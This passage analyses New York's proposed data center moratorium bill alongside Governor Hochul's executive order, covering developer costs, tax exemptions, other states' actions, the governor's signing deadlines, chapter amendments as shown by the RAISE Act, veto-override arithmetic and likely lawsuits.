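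The adjustment is also the hardest cost to predict, because the PSC hasn't designed it and it could be close to nothing in a year when power is plentiful. A bank asked to lend $1 billion would want to know the likely range, which no one could give today. Opponents would have a stronger case if they focused on this clause, which the Business Council's memo doesn't discuss.

An AI company could probably afford the whole list. Its chips alone would cost $600 million a year, and the adjustment and the certificates together would add less than 8% to that in the early 2030s. The risk is that it will still choose Pennsylvania if that is cheaper. A cryptocurrency mine would struggle, because electricity is its main expense and an extra 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour could wipe out its profit.

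Taxes might affect developers' decisions more than anything in the bill. More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and Hochul wants to repeal New York's exemptions for very large sites. At a combined rate of 8%, a company would owe $240 million on $3 billion of chips, and would owe tax again each time it replaced them. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption wouldn't have come without it. That estimate depends on many assumptions, but developers clearly care about this tax. Other states may also become less generous. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, told King that lawmakers in many of them are considering reducing or ending their exemptions.

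Most of the opponents' memos also predate Hochul's order, which has already stopped many of the projects they were worried about. If DPS finishes its review on July 14, 2027, and Hochul signs the bill on December 31, 2026, the bill would delay projects of 50 megawatts or more about five and a half months longer than the order would. It would add a full year for sites between 20 and 50 megawatts. Bisnow wrote that the order set back a $10 billion pipeline of data centers, much of it at an early stage. At about $10 million per megawatt for construction, that would pay for roughly 1,000 megawatts, a tenth of the queue.

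### What other states have done

New York appears to be the only state with a statewide pause. Lawmakers in 15 states were considering bans, but none had taken effect by July 1, according to Hughes. ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, describes Hochul's July 14 order as the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers. Maine came closest to enacting one, but Governor Mills vetoed its 18-month moratorium, so there is no evidence from Maine about how a pause affects investment.

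Of the three laws that New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in July, one creates a separate rate-setting process for data centers, another ends a profit bonus that utilities earn for belonging to the regional grid, and the third requires state approval for some transmission projects, according to readMedia. None of them pauses construction, so a developer who moved to New Jersey to escape New York's bill would avoid the pause but still face special rates.

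Local governments have moved faster than states. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July, according to an Inside Climate News headline linked from Dalban's article. In New York, the town of Oneonta passed a 12-month moratorium in May after the company Eco-Yotta sought to rezone more than 150 acres of farmland. Brookhaven, on Long Island, was considering an 18-month moratorium in July.

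Rejecting the bill wouldn't necessarily give investors certainty. Without statewide rules, a developer can spend two years on a project and then lose it to a town board's vote, as TeraWulf may in Lansing. Clear state standards might calm some local opposition, though the bill wouldn't stop towns from imposing their own bans.

### What it would mean for AI

The Lexington Institute's *Gov. Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Veto Deliberations*, an opinion piece, argues that the bill would effectively keep all new data centers out of New York and hold the state back in the AI boom. The first claim is wrong, because sites under 20 megawatts could still get permits and larger ones could apply again after a year. The second is partly right about New York, but the bill would have little effect on AI as a whole.

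The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, estimates that New York's data centers used about 4 million megawatt-hours in 2023, a little under 3% of the national total. The state has 132 data centers, mostly in Manhattan and Buffalo, according to Casper. Many of the older ones serve banks, websites and telephone networks and have little to do with training AI.

Future growth is a better measure of what the pause would affect. NYISO forecasts 1,700 megawatts by 2036, or about 170 megawatts a year. Berkeley Lab's projections for 2023 to 2028 imply that US data centers will add between 3,400 and 9,200 megawatts of average demand each year. New York's share would be 2% to 5%, and a pause would delay some of the state's growth by a year or move it elsewhere.

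AI training can move easily because the finished model's users don't need to be nearby. Answering their requests depends only slightly more on location. The American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), a letter asking Hochul for a veto, warns that the pause could discourage investment in the computing that banks use for fraud detection and lending decisions. But a signal takes about 2 milliseconds to travel 125 miles through optical fiber and back, so a bank in Manhattan could use a data center in Pennsylvania without noticing the difference. High-speed stock trading is an exception, but the bill wouldn't close the data centers that already handle it.

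Moving the computers could raise emissions, as IBEW Local 43 argues, if they end up in a state that burns more coal. It could also slow AI slightly, because sites with enough power are scarce across the country and losing any of them makes the rest more expensive. If developers really intended to build all 9,682 megawatts in New York's queue, which equals one to three years of national growth, a long ban would be a noticeable loss. A one-year pause in New York alone matters much less than what Virginia and Texas decide.

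## What can the governor do, and what would follow from each choice?

Hochul can sign the bill as passed, sign it after agreeing on changes with the Legislature, veto it, or do nothing. Signing with changes looks most likely. The original text would then probably apply for the first few months of 2027, until the changes became law. Whichever she chose, her executive order would stay in force unless she withdrew it.

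### How long she has

The state constitution sets the governor's deadlines (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*). Once the Legislature presents a bill, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with her objections. If she does neither, it becomes law without her signature. After the Legislature's final adjournment, she has thirty days, and a bill she doesn't sign in that time dies, which is called a pocket veto.

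The constitution sets no deadline for presenting a bill to the governor. The Assembly's rules allow 45 days for a bill that returns to it in June, according to *The Bill Passed*, a guide by Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government. For the data center bill, the deadline would have been July 19. In practice, the Legislature waits for the governor's office to ask for a bill.

Hochul has good reason to negotiate before asking for the bill, because once it is delivered, her ten days to act have begun and legislators can't take it back to fix the text. New York's highest court ended the Legislature's practice of recalling bills from the governor in *King v. Cuomo* (1993).

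It is surprisingly unclear when the Legislature adjourns. It hasn't formally done so since the 1970s, and Reinvent Albany suspects that every pocket veto since then has been unconstitutional. By custom, the ten-day rule covers bills delivered through December 21, and the thirty-day rule covers the rest of the year:

| Delivery | Deadline | If Hochul does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| December 7 | December 18 | The bill becomes law |
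| December 21 | January 1 | The bill probably becomes law |
| December 22 | January 21 | The bill dies |
| December 31 | January 30 | The bill dies |

The December 21 row is uncertain because, under another interpretation, the thirty-day rule starts once fewer than ten days, excluding Sundays, remain in the year, which in 2026 happens after December 19. The count for the last two dates includes Sundays, as *New York State Legislative Process*, from the New York City Bar Association, does. Reinvent Albany excludes Sundays, which would move the final deadline to February 4.

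Bloomberg Government wrote in June that Hochul had until December to approve the bill, but she would also have most of January if it were delivered to her late. Her office largely controls the delivery date, so she can also choose whether the bill would become law or fail if she took no action.

### What would bind developers in January 2027

This table covers two projects that need discretionary DEC permits, have incomplete applications, and haven't started construction. It applies once Hochul has acted or her deadline has passed.

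| Hochul's choice | 30 MW project | 60 MW project | Bill's wage and steel rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs as passed | Paused | Paused by the bill and the order | Apply |
| Signs with changes | Paused, at least until the changes pass | Paused by the bill and the order | Apply, at least until the changes pass |
| Vetoes | Can get permits | Paused by the order | Don't apply |
| Does nothing, ten-day rule | Paused | Paused by the bill and the order | Apply |
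| Does nothing, thirty-day rule | Can get permits | Paused by the order | Don't apply |

If Hochul signs, the hearing requirement and the rule on feasible on-site renewable power would also apply immediately. Most of the costs would come later. In January, no developer would yet be paying the new electricity rates or know what it owed its host community, and the required renewable shares wouldn't start until 2030.

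The Legislature passed the bill 40 days before Hochul issued her order, so nothing in the bill repeals the order. A project of 50 megawatts or more would be subject to both. Developers and DEC could disagree about projects already under construction, which the bill exempts and the order doesn't. A developer could argue that a statute outranks an executive order. DEC could reply that an exemption from one pause doesn't entitle anyone to a permit. Hochul could settle this by amending her order when she signs the bill.

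### How a chapter amendment works

When a governor wants changes to a passed bill, she can sign it in exchange for a promise that the Legislature will amend it in the next session. The governor, the leaders of both houses and the sponsors negotiate in private, according to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*. The deal isn't legally binding, but the group knows of no case in which one fell through. Until the governor signs the amendment, the original text is the law.

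The best recent example is the RAISE Act, which regulates companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The Legislature passed it in June 2025 and Hochul signed it on December 19. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same criticism could apply to the data center bill, which doesn't define "same site" or "commencing construction".

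The amendment rewrote much of the law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes:

| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for advanced models, including over $5 million on one | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
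| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Removed |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required by the day of release |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |

The amendment made a few rules stricter but removed the law's central prohibition, so a chapter amendment can change a bill's substance as well as its wording. News reports can also present the deal as if it were already the law. On the day Hochul signed, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) gave the maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million, but the text she had signed still set them at $10 million and $30 million.

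The amendment took 98 days. Legislators introduced it on January 6, the second house passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The same delay would matter for the data center bill because the bill takes effect on signing. If Hochul signed on December 18 after agreeing to raise the threshold to 50 megawatts, the change would become law on March 26 on the same schedule. Until then, DEC couldn't issue permits for a new 30-megawatt project, even though the agreed change would exempt it. Most developers could wait three months, but a contractor buying steel in January would have a harder choice, since the bill's rule would apply even if an amendment was about to add a waiver.

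### What they are likely to bargain over

The 20-megawatt threshold is an obvious candidate for amendment because a number is easy to change. In August, Foley & Lardner called a compromise between the bill's threshold and the order's an open question for developers. Hochul has made this kind of deal before. In 2022, the Legislature passed a bill letting the state comptroller review certain contracts above $85,000 in advance, and she agreed to sign it if the figure rose to $125,000. The data center bill's sponsors could accept a higher threshold and still cover most of the electricity demand in NYISO's queue, but residents near smaller sites would lose protection.

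The renewable requirements may be harder for Hochul to accept as written. She has already agreed to weaken the state's climate law, and the bill gives no credit for nuclear power, which the state wants to expand. Counting nuclear power toward the 90% requirement would be a natural compromise, but Earthjustice wants a stricter rule.

Hochul and the sponsors agree on the aim of the rate class, so they are more likely to argue about the details. The order requires a working group to report on grid connections and cost sharing about 90 days after it forms, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. If the group formed on its September 12 deadline, its report is due around December 11, when Hochul may be deciding on the bill. She could ask to leave the yearly price adjustment to the PSC, which is waiting for its staff's recommendations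 in February.

In November, the governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped utilities from charging customers for some legal and workers' compensation costs, on the grounds that those costs were "not entirely under their control". She might object similarly to section 5 of the data center bill, which would block a utility's rate request until the new class and the PSC's price adjustment were ready.

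Legislators have some leverage too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul wants them to pass bills in the 2027 session on data centers' tax breaks and on who pays for infrastructure. She needs their votes for both, and a veto would annoy the legislators most interested in the subject.

### Could the Legislature override a veto?

On paper, the June votes were enough. An override takes two-thirds of all the members elected to each house, so absent members count the same as those who vote no. Ballotpedia's *New York Legislature* gives 63 senators and 150 Assembly members:

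- In the Senate, two-thirds is 42. The bill got 43, by the better count.
- In the Assembly, two-thirds is 100. The bill got 102.

An override would fail if it lost two senators or three Assembly members. Some supporters might be unwilling to vote against a governor of their own party, especially one who had already imposed a pause.

Time would be a bigger problem. A vetoed bill goes back to the house where it started, here the Assembly, and the Senate votes only if the Assembly votes to override. If Hochul vetoed the bill on December 18, both houses would have to meet and vote within 13 days, over Christmas. The Legislature can't override a pocket veto at all.

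The Legislature hasn't overridden a veto in recent history, according to City & State's *Hochul issues rare pocket veto* (2025). Its leaders can still use large majorities to threaten an override when they negotiate. But that threat is weaker in late December, and the leaders will soon need Hochul's cooperation on the state budget.

Legislators serve two-year terms, and the current terms end on December 31, so the members elected in November would have to introduce a new bill and pass it through both houses again. The governor could still veto it. Hochul pocket vetoed a bill on retired judges at the start of 2022, then vetoed it when lawmakers passed it again.

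### What happens if she does nothing

Hochul is unlikely to let the bill become law without her signature, because the whole bill would then take effect without any agreed changes. Reinvent Albany found no recent case of a New York bill becoming law this way.

The governor has rarely used the pocket veto. By February 2025, she had used it three times since taking office in 2021, according to City & State. A regular veto generally comes with a memo explaining it, but the memo for her third pocket veto, of a school bus bill, gave no reason. It would be strange to pocket veto a bill with this much public attention without explanation. But she could still want the bill delivered after December 21 because that would give her more time to negotiate. Developers would then spend much of January under the order alone, with extra time to break ground.

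### What Hochul has indicated

In June, Hochul told reporters in Buffalo that she was worried about data centers draining the grid, but she didn't commit to signing or vetoing the bill (BTPM's *Hochul* (2026)). When she issued the order in July, her office said the order didn't rule out her signing the bill, according to Hughes.

Others took the order as a rejection of the bill. The law firm Hodgson Russ predicted that Hochul would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. That forecast was reasonable in July, but its only stated basis was the order. The Post-Journal (2026) reported that she had chosen not to sign it, but she hadn't made a decision. Phillips Lytle described the order as the result of talks between Hochul and the Legislature, which makes it look less like a rejection.

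Hochul won re-election on November 3. On November 9, Lewis (2026) was still asking in *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* how she would act on the year's remaining bills. Hochul doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about the data center bill since the election. The best evidence of her current view is secondhand. Earthjustice said on December 4 that she had indicated she would sign the bill. Earthjustice wants her to sign, but it would have little reason to invent a commitment she could deny the same day.

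Her other recent decisions show that a veto is still possible. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in a batch completed on November 23, with chapter amendments for at least five of those she signed. The vetoed bills included one requiring AI systems to warn users about errors. The batch was the first of the year to include several controversial bills, so its veto rate of about a third is a more useful guide than her record over the summer, when she mostly signed easy ones. Given these decisions and Earthjustice's report, a signature with a chapter amendment seems considerably more likely than a veto.

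### Lawsuits filed and lawsuits predicted

No one appears to have sued over the order as of early December. In July, the law firm Thompson Hine called legal challenges likely and suggested that developers could base them on property rights, existing contracts, pending applications or the limits of the governor's power.

The property claim looks weak for most of these companies. New York courts generally protect a builder who has a valid permit and has done substantial work under it, and a company with an incomplete application doesn't have a permit. The argument about the governor's power is stronger. State law sets deadlines for DEC to act on permit applications, and outside a declared emergency a governor can't normally suspend a statute by order. DEC could answer that the time limit starts only once an application is complete. Signing the bill would make the pause safer from this challenge,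 because the Legislature can change deadlines it set.

The lawsuits filed so far concern individual projects. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the Sierra Club sued over $472 million in subsidies for Stream's data center, alleging that the Genesee County development agency approved them without a full environmental review, according to Native News Online. TeraWulf's subsidiary is suing Lansing over public records and meetings. Neither case would decide whether the order or the bill is lawful.

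If the bill became law, a developer could also claim that it interferes with interstate commerce. Courts often strike down state laws that favor local companies, but this bill treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike and doesn't require renewable power to come from New York. The steel rule is more vulnerable because it discriminates against foreign suppliers on private projects. States have more freedom to favor domestic suppliers when they are spending their own money.

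The federal government is trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a uniform national policy and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The order also used federal funding as leverage against states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In March, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws with federal ones, but Congress has not done so.

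The data center bill is a poor target for this effort. It regulates buildings, permits and utility rates, which states have long controlled, and it doesn't restrict what an AI model can do. Trump's order also asked for a federal law that would leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, except for general permitting reforms. For New York, the more serious federal risk is still a challenge, based on FERC's authority, to the yearly price adjustment.
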